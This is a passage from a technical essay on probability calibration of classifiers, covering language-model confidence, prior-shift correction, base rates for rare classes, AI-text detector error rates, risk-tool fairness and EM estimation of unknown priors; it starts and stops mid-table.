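| Percentage stated after the answer | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
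| Phrase chosen after the answer | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |

The token probabilities were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were badly overconfident. Their ECE of 0.223 is not much better than the 0.277 that comes from claiming certainty every time. Having the model choose a phrase such as "very confident", which Cook and Song counted as 80%, gave the best ECE and Brier score. A calibration map could lower the ECE of the token probabilities without changing how they rank answers, but no map could make five phrases rank answers as the token probabilities do. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to help but did not test it.

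Replacing the labels with single letters lowers accuracy and makes scores depend on the choice of letter. Plaud and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a statement was true, with A standing for "true" and B for "false". They then swapped the letters and measured how much the probability of the same answer changed. The average change was 23.2 percentage points for Mistral, 19.7 for Llama, 5.6 for Qwen and 4.0 for Gemma.

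Qwen's change may be small partly because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a score of 0.5 to 0.73 but a score of 0.99 only to 0.996, so a preference for one letter would barely affect scores like these.

Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random for each question so that the letter preference averages out over a dataset. This helps measure overall calibration, but the score for any one question still depends partly on how the letters were assigned. Asking twice with the letters swapped and averaging the two scores would remove more of the effect, but would double the number of queries.

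Restricting a model's answers can also distort its scores. Suppose a model must label a comment "joy" or "sadness". Without the restriction, it would give 6% to "joy", 1% to "sadness", 30% to synonyms of joy, 20% to synonyms of sadness and the rest to other words. The usual method keeps only the two labels and rescales their scores to add up to 100%, so "joy" gets 6/7, or 86%. If each synonym counts toward its label, "joy" gets 36/57, or 63%.

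Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, correct for this by adding up, for each label, the probabilities of words that the model represents similarly. They tested the method on two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. For Qwen-3-1.7B, on Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the ECE fell from 0.57 to about 0.07 and the Brier score from 0.84 to 0.59. On online comments where annotators disagreed about toxicity, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The classifier remained weak. On the emotion task, its macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that treats all classes equally and has a maximum of 1) rose only from 0.23 to 0.27, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence.

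Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, but a user may still be able to check whether a probability reaches a given threshold. If the company lets users add a constant to a token's score before the model chooses, the user can subtract 2.2, the log-odds of 0.9, from the score of the token for "harmful". The model then answers "harmful" only if that token's original probability was at least 0.9.

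One such question per case is enough to estimate the Brier score. The user draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. For a harmful message, the penalty is 2(1 − t) if the hidden score s is below t and 0 otherwise. Over all thresholds, the penalty averages to the integral of 2(1 − t) from s to 1, which is (1 − s)², the squared error. Plaud and colleagues used the same idea to fit temperatures, and on average recovered over 98% of the improvement available when the probabilities are visible.

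### Different cases with the same score

Calibration concerns the probability of the class given the score, whereas a person deciding about one message would like the probability given the message itself. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the expected penalty of a classifier into three parts so that the difference can be measured:

expected penalty = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

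Of the 100 messages from the first section that score 0.95, 70 are harmful. These are 48 of the 50 with an unfamiliar link and 22 of the 50 without one. With squared error, the calibration loss is (0.95 − 0.70)², or 0.0625. The grouping loss is the average squared distance between 0.70 and the two groups' probabilities of harm, 0.96 and 0.44, which is 0.0676. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.96 × 0.04 and 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.1424. These add up to 0.2725, the filter's average squared error on these messages. A calibration map removes the calibration loss but leaves the other two unchanged.

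Nobody can calculate the grouping loss exactly for real messages, because the probability given the full text is unknown. An analyst can estimate a lower bound by dividing the cases with the same score into groups, here by whether the message contains a link, and measuring how much the share of harmful messages differs between groups. Any differences inside a group add to the loss. Suppose the 50 messages without a link fall into two groups of 25, with 20 harmful messages in one and 2 in the other. The grouping loss is then 0.132 instead of 0.068, and the irreducible loss shrinks by the same amount.

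Binning also distorts estimates of grouping loss. If an analyst puts all scores from 0.5 to 1 in one bin, some of the variation inside it comes from differences that the score already captured. This makes the grouping loss look larger, whereas the cancelling errors described earlier make the calibration loss look smaller. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore subtract the part that binning creates and correct for noise in small groups. Using this method, they found grouping loss in existing image and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

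A classifier can even be calibrated and make the best possible yes-or-no decisions, yet still give every case the wrong probability. Suppose a filter gives a set of messages a score of 0.7, when half of them have a true probability of 0.55 and half have 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter correctly flags them all. But a platform that deletes only messages with a probability above 0.8 should delete half of them, and it can't identify which half from the scores.

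### One person in many groups

The analyst in these calculations divided the messages by link, but another analyst could have divided them differently. This is the reference class problem from the first section, applied here to scored messages. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with Alice, whose probability of dying within a year depends on which group's death rate one uses.

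*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different number.

A narrower group seems better because it resembles the individual more closely. Suppose a message with a score of 0.95 contains an unfamiliar link and comes from a five-year-old account. Of the messages with a link, 96% are harmful. Of the 100 messages, 20 come from accounts that old, and 6 of those (30%) are harmful. Either percentage could be the message's probability. If three messages have both features and one of them is harmful, the share is 33%, but three messages are far too few to rely on. Adding more features eventually leaves a group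 containing only the message itself, where the share of harmful messages is either 0% or 100%.

The problem matters for fairness because many writers think a risk score should be calibrated separately for each racial group, so that a score of 0.7 "means the same thing" for a Black and a white defendant. Hu (2024) replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that people belong to many groups at once. Among defendants who score 0.7, the predicted outcome could occur for 70% of Black defendants and 70% of white ones, but for 50% of those under 25 and 90% of older ones. A judge who faces a young Black defendant then has no reason to use the 70% figure for Black defendants rather than the 50% figure for those under 25. Calibrating the score for both race and age leaves the same question about employment or family.

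Hu adds that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every possible group. For any other predictor, one can define a group of only the people it got wrong, and its scores will be miscalibrated for that group.

### Whether one case has a probability

One answer is that Alice has a probability of her own, and a group's rate is the average of its members' probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* calls this the individual-to-group perspective. Nobody can observe Alice's probability, but we can still test a model that assigns one to each person. If its predictions for a large group average 2% but 5% of the group die, at least some of those predictions are wrong.

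The same reasoning limits how far two good models can disagree. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 messages a probability of 0.9 and another gives each of them 0.6. They can't both match the share of harmful messages, and at least one must be off by 0.15 or more. But two models can both match that share if one gives higher probabilities to some messages and lower probabilities to others. For example, one could give 0.44 to all 50 messages without a link, while another gives 0.8 to half of them and 0.08 to the other half. Both average 0.44, so only a test on smaller groups could tell them apart.

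A harder question for this position is what information the individual probability depends on. If the classifier also used the sender's history, the same message would have a different posterior. Conditioning on everything about the world might avoid this, but the only probabilities left may be 0 and 1.

Others deny that such a probability exists. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. This applies even to gambling. The 1 in 6 for a die comes from treating the die as symmetrical and ignoring how it was thrown, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual odds. Ferrer and Ramos similarly call the "true distribution of the data" ill-defined, since nobody knows it outside simulations.

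On this view, predicted probabilities are useful if their sum over a set of cases equals the number of cases in which the event happens. Höltgen proves that if this holds for every set of cases with the same stakes, a decision-maker's total expected benefit equals the total benefit received. The decision-maker can then choose the better policy without knowing which cases will turn out badly.

The equal-stakes condition matters because a filter can be calibrated over all 100 messages but not over the ones that cost the most. Suppose a harmful message that gets through costs a platform $10 if it contains a link and $1 if it doesn't. If all 100 messages score 0.70 and half contain links, the predicted cost of letting them through is 50 × 0.7 × $10 plus 50 × 0.7 × $1, or $385. The actual cost is 48 × $10 plus 22 × $1, or $502. So even if single messages have no probabilities of their own, some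 calibrated scores are better than others, and a platform that checks only the overall average can lose money.

A third group of researchers leaves the question of existence open and asks for calibration within many groups at once. Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with introducing this idea, called multicalibration, in 2018. It requires calibration within every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify, including overlapping groups such as young people, Black people and young Black people.

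A developer can bring scores closer to observed frequencies by finding a group whose average score differs from the observed frequency of the class in that group, then shifting the group's scores by the difference. Each shift lowers the expected squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the difference. For a group with 5% of the cases and a difference of 0.1, that is 0.0005. The squared error is always between 0 and 1, so the process must end after at most 2,000 corrections of this size.

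Multicalibration doesn't fully resolve Hu's objection, since it leaves out the group of people for whom the model was wrong. But that group couldn't guide a decision, because nobody can identify it before the outcomes are known. The objection still applies to the claim that calibration for a few chosen groups makes a score mean the same thing for each person in them.

The number of labelled cases limits how precisely a developer can check calibration. If 70% of the 100 labelled cases in a group belong to the class, the margin of error on that share is about 9 percentage points either way. A developer who checks hundreds of groups of that size will find some that look miscalibrated by chance, and correcting them would make the scores worse.

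## Which prior to use, and why most alarms for rare classes are false

Calibration holds only for the mix of cases on which a developer checked it. Suppose a filter's scores match the observed frequencies among messages that users have reported, of which 23.5% are harmful. On ordinary traffic, where 1% are harmful, the same scores will be far too high, even if harmful and harmless messages read the same in both places. A developer who knows both base rates can convert the scores with a short formula. (Estimating an unknown base rate is a separate problem.)

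### Converting a score to a new base rate

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the formula by writing Bayes' theorem twice, once for the training data and once for the place of use. With P_t for probabilities in the training data and P for those in use,

P_t(x | c) = P_t(c | x) P_t(x) / P_t(c)

P(x | c) = P(c | x) P(x) / P(c)

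They assume label shift, so the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both settings and the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for the new posterior gives

P(c | x) = [P_t(x) / P(x)] × P_t(c | x) × P(c) / P_t(c)

The factor in square brackets is hard to calculate, but we don't need it because it is the same for every class and the posteriors must add up to 1. We can multiply each class's score by the ratio of its new prior to its training prior, as Richard and Lippmann did, and then divide each result by the sum of the results.

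Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages gives a message a score of 0.9 for "harmful", and 1% of messages in use are harmful. Multiplying each class's score by the ratio of its base rate in use to its share of the training data gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 for "harmful" and 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198 for "harmless". The posterior probability that the message is harmful is therefore 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or 8.3%.

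For two classes, the odds form is quicker:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / training prior odds)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The training prior odds were 1 and the new prior odds are 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8.3% again. A score from this filter has to reach 0.99 before the message is as likely to be harmful as not.

Any developer who resamples the training data needs this step. Suppose a platform has a million labelled messages, 10,000 of them harmful, and the developer balances the classes by discarding 980,000 of the 990,000 harmless ones. For every kind of text, the ratio of harmful to harmless messages is now 99 times what it was. A classifier that learns these data perfectly learns odds that are 99 times too high, and the correction divides them by 99. Including each harmful message 99 times has the same effect as discarding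 harmless ones. A developer who discards harmless messages must do so at random, though, given Richard and Lippmann's warning about selecting confusing cases.

The formula also magnifies errors in the original score. If an overconfident filter outputs 0.99 where 0.9 would be right for balanced data, the corrected posterior is 50% instead of 8.3%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) warn in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* that the method relies on a well-calibrated classifier.

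They also tested whether correcting the scores works better than retraining the network on examples drawn in the new proportions. The table gives accuracy in percent on image benchmarks where the class proportions changed between training and testing.

| Benchmark | Change in proportions | Uncorrected | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Uneven to even | 31.7 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
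| CIFAR-100 | Even to uneven | 63.8 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| Places365 | Uneven to even | 25.1 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet | Uneven to even | 34.3 | 37.3 | 30.0 |

Correction beat retraining every time, although each network was retrained only once. Retraining probably did badly on the uneven sets because it repeated the same few examples of the rare classes. The method of estimating the training prior made a large difference on Places365, a set of photos of places. Sipka and colleagues got 33.0% when they used the network's average output on its training data as the training prior, but only 28.0% when they counted the labels.

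### How strong a flag for a rare class must be

At a base rate of 1%, as the first section showed, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. For a flag to be right with probability α at any base rate π, the odds form gives the bound that Pollanen calls the likelihood ratio wall:

likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The second factor grows quickly as the class gets rarer:

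| Base rate | Ratio needed to be right 50% of the time | 75% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 291 |
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 |

In most US jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of defendants released before trial are arrested for a violent felony during that time. Pollanen estimates that the tools courts use to predict these arrests have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6.

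The most direct evidence comes from 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. It labeled as "high risk" for violence 39.6% of those who were later re-arrested for a violent offense and 9.2% of those who weren't, a ratio of 4.3 (95% interval 3.1 to 5.8). The base rate was 17.3%, because the data used a broader definition of violent re-offending. Of the defendants labeled high risk, 47% were re-arrested for a violent offense. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, that share would be 12%.

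The estimate is less precise for other tools because validation studies usually report only the AUC, another name for the AUROC of the previous section. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violence, from which Pollanen infers ratios in the low single digits. But the AUC covers all possible cut-offs, and a strict enough cut-off may have a much higher ratio. Pollanen answers that such a cut-off would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to violence.

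The base rates come from defendants whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate among all defendants is higher. Pollanen says this makes the analysis more conservative, but that seems backwards, since a base rate that is too low overstates the ratio a tool needs. The tools would probably still fall short after correcting this error. If the base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would still need a ratio of about 16.

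How often a flag must be right depends on what people do with it. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of danger before a judge detains someone on that ground, and federal judges in a survey put that phrase at about 75%. At a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 97 to reach that probability. A flag that is right 12% of the time could still justify a small, harmless step, such as an extra phone call before the court date. Pollanen limits the argument to decisions like detention, where at 12% a court would lock up more than eight people for each violent offense it prevented.

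### Recalibration leaves the ratio alone

Pollanen proves that recalibrating the scores can't get a developer over the wall. Let f be any strictly increasing function and t the cut-off on the original score S. Then f(S) is at least f(t) exactly when S is at least t, so the cut-off f(t) on the new scores flags the same people as t did on the old ones. The sensitivity, the false positive rate and their ratio are therefore unchanged.

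Platt scaling, temperature scaling with two classes and the known-prior correction are strictly increasing functions of the score in normal use. Isotonic regression can give different scores the same probability, which removes some cut-offs but can't create better ones.

The proof compares matching cut-offs, so it doesn't cover an operator who corrects the balanced filter for a base rate of 1% but still flags everything above 0.9. The filter will then flag only messages that used to score above 0.9989. Those flags may well have a higher likelihood ratio, but the operator could have got the same flags by raising the old cut-off to 0.9989, and will miss more harmful messages either way.

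### A detector of AI-written text at several base rates

Detectors of AI-written text are a good test case because independent researchers have recently measured their errors. These detectors often report a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated". *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that nobody can read this as a posterior without knowing what share of the calibration data was AI-written. If that share was 50%, a 98% score implies a probability of only 33% in a class where 1% of essays are AI-written.

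In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains AI text, mainly using the open version of Pangram, a commercial detector. They measured its false positive rate on web pages from before 2022, when almost no page contained AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Pangram caught 72% of the texts in a benchmark of fully AI-written English. The table combines that figure with the false positive rates for three kinds of site. The last two columns use their estimate of how many pages of each kind contained AI text in August 2026.

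| Site | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior at 1% | at 10% | at 50% | Estimated share | Posterior at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gov | 3.4% | 21 | 18% | 70% | 95% | 5.8% | 57% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 33 | 25% | 78% | 97% | 6.1% | 68% |
| .com | 5.2% | 14 | 12% | 61% | 93% | 29.5% | 85% |

The detector has its highest false positive rate on .com sites, yet a flag there is the most likely to be right because many more of those pages contain AI text. The last column is approximate because the error rates are for English pages while the shares cover all languages, and because the benchmark texts mostly come from models of around 2023. Other benchmarks put sensitivity anywhere from 66% to 100%, but across that range the .gov figure varies only from 54% to 64%.

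The false positive rate matters more, and laboratory tests can badly understate it. Visokay and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022. At a base rate of 10%, this increase lowers the posterior from 89% to 64%. On pages in English and another language, the detector flagged 28.5%. An estimated 20.2% of such pages now contain AI text, so even if the detector caught all of them, only 47% of its flags would be correct. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

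The commercial versions are much stronger. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Judging from its overlap with the open version, it caught about 87% of the benchmark's AI texts. These rates give a likelihood ratio of roughly 8,700, so at a base rate of 1%, about 99% of flags would be right. The base rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the flags were false. As a rule of thumb, most alarms from a sensitive detector are false when the class is rarer than the detector's false positive rate. A 1% base rate is therefore very low for the open version but not for Pangram 4.

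Published rates for other versions are similar. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 0.04% and a false negative rate of 0.14% for version 3.3. At these error rates, a flag would be right 96% of the time if the base rate is 1% and 71% of the time if it is 0.1%.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.00% and a sensitivity of 96.7% for version 4.1. With a false positive rate of zero, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior of 100% at any base rate, which no finite test can justify. If a test on n human texts produces no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 1,000 texts that is 0.3%, and the posterior at a base rate of 1% could be as low as 76.5%.

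### Whose base rate counts

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text makes up about 24% of the whole web. Using that figure as the prior for a flagged .gov page would give a posterior of 87% instead of 57%. The prior should be the base rate for the narrowest group that contains the page and for which the analyst also has error rates. The exception is when the classifier has already used the information that defines the group. If a detector took the web address as an input, its score would already be higher for .com pages, and a .com prior would count the address twice.

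The false positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on applications to a US master's program. On essays from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays a year. An admissions office that judges applicants needs the share of applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay, which was higher, at 0.8%, because each applicant submitted several essays.

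Isley and colleagues couldn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows which later applicants really used AI, but an upper limit on the share of false flags doesn't require it. If the false positive rate is still 0.8%, false flags can make up at most 0.8% of all applicants, even if none of them used AI. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 56.1% of applicants, so at most 0.8/56.1, or 1.4%, of the flags were false. It flagged 69.3% of international and 38.6% of domestic applicants, but the limit is low for both groups (1.2% and 2.1%). The choice of subgroup matters little when every subgroup's base rate is far above the false positive rate.

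The definition of a flag can matter more. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that Pangram labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, the share of applicants flagged was 11.9% in 2022 and 63.0% in 2025. If all the 2022 flags were false and the false positive rate didn't change, up to 19% of the 2025 flags could be false.

The gap between screening everyone and checking one suspect is much larger. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that tracks 1,000 indicators, such as places visited, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator and a 0.0226% chance of matching at least 15 of the 1,000, so a city of a million innocent people produces about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10^35, which could be mistaken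 for proof of a flagged person's guilt.

Suppose the city also contains ten real targets and the system flags them all. Then only about 4% of the people flagged are real targets. If detectives already think there is a 10% chance that a particular person is a target, on grounds unrelated to the indicators, the same flag raises that probability to 99.8%.

Small trials can hide this effect. In a British test of live face recognition for immigration enforcement, cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, with one arrest and no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration*. That is better than the target rate of 0.1%, which would have meant seven or eight false alerts, but it is also consistent with a true rate of up to 0.04%, or 400 false alerts per million faces.

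Error rates can also differ between subgroups, and then a single likelihood ratio misleads even if the base rate is right. In 2025 the Home Office commissioned a test of the software that UK police use to search custody photos, published as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that still produce a match. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that this rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

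Suppose the suspect is in the database in 10% of searches, and the software always finds them when they are. A match is then right 99.6% of the time for a white suspect, 74% for an Asian suspect and 67% for a Black suspect. An officer who knew only the average error rate would trust matches of Black suspects too much.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces successfully pressed to keep a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

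### Equal predictive values and equal error rates

Better software can close the gap in face searches, because nothing about the groups forces the error rates apart. When the base rates themselves differ, some gaps are unavoidable. For any group with base rate π,

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, the last factor is the same for both. Their predictive values can then be equal only if their base rates are.

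Suppose a tool flags 60% of future offenders and 10% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 30%, it flags 180 future offenders and 70 others, so 72% of its flags are correct. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%, it flags 60 future offenders and 90 others, so 40% of its flags are correct. To reach 72% in the second group while still flagging 60 future offenders, the tool could wrongly flag only 23 people, a false positive rate of 2.6% instead of 10%.

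The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Pollanen credits this result to Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) and a related result for scores to Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2017).

The version for scores has a short proof. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average over the whole group equals its base rate π. Let a be the average score of the people who belong to the class and b the average of those who don't. Then πa + (1 − π)b = π, which rearranges to

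b / (1 − a) = π / (1 − π)

If two groups have the same a and b, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must also be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a = 1 and b = 0.

These results became famous through a dispute over the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. In Pollanen's analysis of the violence label, the false positive rate is 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. Since the groups had different re-arrest rates, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides.

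Defenders of equal predictive value argue that error rates can differ between groups even when a tool applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose we know each person's true risk of offending and flag everyone whose risk is 60%. Group A has 500 people at 60% and 500 at 10%, and group B has 100 at 60% and 900 at 10%. In both groups, 60% of the people we flag would offend. We also flag 200 of the 650 people in A who wouldn't offend (31%), but only 40 of the 850 in B (4.7%). Equalizing these false alarm rates would mean treating two people with the same risk differently because of their group.

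Defenders of equal error rates focus on innocent people, who in this example are more than six times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. The argument from true risk also depends on the scores being true risks. COMPAS predicts arrests, and Pollanen notes that arrests may reflect how closely the police watch a neighborhood as well as what people there do. If so, part of the difference in base rates is an error, and a tool can have equal predictive value across groups for arrests but not for crimes. Heavier policing of one group can also lower the likelihood ratio that a tool can reach for that group.

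Pollanen argues that when violence is rare, most high-risk labels are wrong whichever of the two criteria a court chooses. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a high-risk label is right 11% of the time. Even if a court equalized that figure across groups, it would still be wrong about eight of every nine people it detained because of the label, in every group.

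## Estimating an unknown prior from unlabelled cases

A platform that starts using its filter in a new country may not know what share of messages there are harmful, and may have no labelled messages from which to estimate it. A developer can still estimate this base rate from the filter's output, because the filter flags more messages when more of them are harmful. This works under label shift, where the class proportions change but the distribution of messages within each class doesn't.

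### Correcting the share of flagged cases

The simplest estimate of the prior is the share of messages that the filter flags. Researchers call this "classify and count", and *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) describes it as the baseline that every genuine method should beat. The filter flags 5.85% of messages when only 1% are harmful, so this estimate is almost six times the true share.

The flagged share consists of correct flags and false ones. With base rate π, sensitivity r and false positive rate f, the flagged share q is

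q = rπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from a screening test. For the message filter, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%.

The developer has to measure the sensitivity r and the false positive rate f on labelled messages from somewhere else, and a small error in f can make the estimate badly wrong. If f is actually 4%, the same flagged share implies a base rate of 0.0185/0.86, or 2.15%. If f is 6%, the formula gives −0.2%, which is impossible. An error in r changes the estimate much less. If r is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate is 1.13%.

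To estimate the base rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the platform has to know the false positive rate to within about 0.17 points, which takes roughly 62,000 labelled harmless messages. Labelling a random sample of about 9,500 messages from the new country would be enough to estimate the base rate directly. For a rare class, the correction therefore saves labor only if the platform can reuse the same error rates many times, for example every day or in every country.

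With more than two classes, the developer needs a confusion matrix, which records how the classifier distributes the cases of each true class among the possible answers. This gives one equation per class:

share assigned to class i = Σ_j P(assigned to i | true class j) × P(j)

The developer measures the left side on the new cases and solves for the class shares P(j). The equations have no unique solution if the classifier doesn't distinguish between two classes. With two classes, this happens when r equals f, which makes the denominator zero.

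The estimate divides any error in the numerator by the gap r − f, known as Youden's J, so a small gap magnifies errors. A strict cut-off that catches 10% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones has a gap of about 0.1, which makes errors about ten times larger. *QuaPy* (2021), a paper about a software library for these methods, describes several rules by George Forman for choosing a cut-off that widens the gap. But lowering the cut-off to widen the gap also lets in more false positives, so for a rare class the gain can disappear.

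### The EM algorithm step by step

The confusion-matrix method uses only the classifier's decisions, not the scores behind them. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores. It applies the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general technique for estimating quantities when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels of the new cases.

If the developer had the labels, they could estimate the base rate by averaging them, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. EM replaces each missing label with a probability. It starts with the training prior as its guess for the base rate and corrects every score to that prior with the formula from the previous section. The average of the corrected scores becomes the new guess. EM then corrects the original scores to the new guess and averages again, repeating until the guess stops changing.

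Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages gives only two scores, 0.947 for a flagged message and 0.095 for an unflagged one. These are the correct posteriors for a base rate of 50%. The filter flags 585 of 10,000 new messages.

| Round | Guess | Corrected score if flagged | Corrected score if not flagged | Average, the next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
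| 2 | 14.5% | 75.3% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 53.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 41.4% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 21.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Limit | 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% | 1% |

EM's estimate of the prior converges to the value that equals the average posterior over the unlabelled cases. If the classifier gives only two distinct scores, this value is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because two scores hold no more information than a yes-or-no flag. Finer scores give EM more information, and EM usually needs fewer rounds when the classifier separates the classes better.

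Each round raises the likelihood of the new data or leaves it unchanged. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the new prior, the logarithm of that likelihood is

Σ_k log Σ_i [P(i) / P_t(i)] P_t(i | x_k)

where x_k is the k-th new case and, as before, P_t refers to the training data and P to the place of use. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local peak of this function. In Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, two of them report that later researchers proved the function concave, so it has no lower peaks. EM can still get stuck if a guess puts every case in one class. If the guess is that 0% of messages are harmful, all the corrected scores are 0 and so is the next guess. They suggest maximizing the function directly instead.

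### Three assumptions and a test

The method rests on three assumptions. The original scores must be close to the true posteriors for the training data. The developer must have sampled the training cases by class, not by content, so that label shift holds. There must also be enough new cases to estimate the class shares.

Saerens and colleagues also give a test of whether the prior has changed. It uses the ratio of the new data's likelihood under the estimated prior to their likelihood under the training prior. If the prior hasn't changed, twice the logarithm of this ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. With two classes, an unchanged prior would give a value above 6.6 about 1% of the time.

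Suppose a filter was developed where 1% of messages are harmful, and is expected to flag 585 of 10,000 messages there. In a new setting it flags 640 of 10,000, which implies a base rate of 1.65%. The test statistic is 5.3, which is not significant at the 1% level. If the filter flagged 6,400 of 100,000, the statistic would be 53, which is significant. But a higher false positive rate could also raise the statistic, so a significant result shows a change in the prior only if label shift holds.

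### The original experiments

The first experiment used an artificial dataset with two classes and 20 measurements per case. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up between 10% and 90%. They repeated this ten times. EM never needed more than five rounds. The table gives average results in percent.

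| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by EM | Accuracy with the true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 20 | 21.4 | 24.2 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 80 | 77.3 | 73.9 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| 90 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Both methods gave estimates biased toward 50%, the share in the training data, but EM's were less biased. Its better estimates hardly improved decisions, since correcting with the confusion-matrix estimate already gave 93.1% accuracy at a true share of 10%. When the true share was still 50%, correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with EM and 0.2 with the confusion matrix. Correcting only when the test was significant would have prevented this loss, because the test was never significant at 50%. It was significant in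 all ten runs at every other share.

Saerens and colleagues then made the scores worse by training on fewer cases. The network's scores differed from the true posteriors by about 0.11 on average with 1,000 training cases, and by about 0.20 with 100. Across all the conditions, EM overestimated the true share of 20% by 3.3 percentage points, and the confusion-matrix method overestimated it by 6.6. Shrinking the new dataset from 1,000 cases to 100 made little difference. However, these results are averages over ten runs and don't show how much single estimates vary, so they are weaker support for using small datasets than they seem.

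They also tested three medical datasets, with 50 training cases per class and a true share of 20%.

| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by EM | Accuracy with the true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
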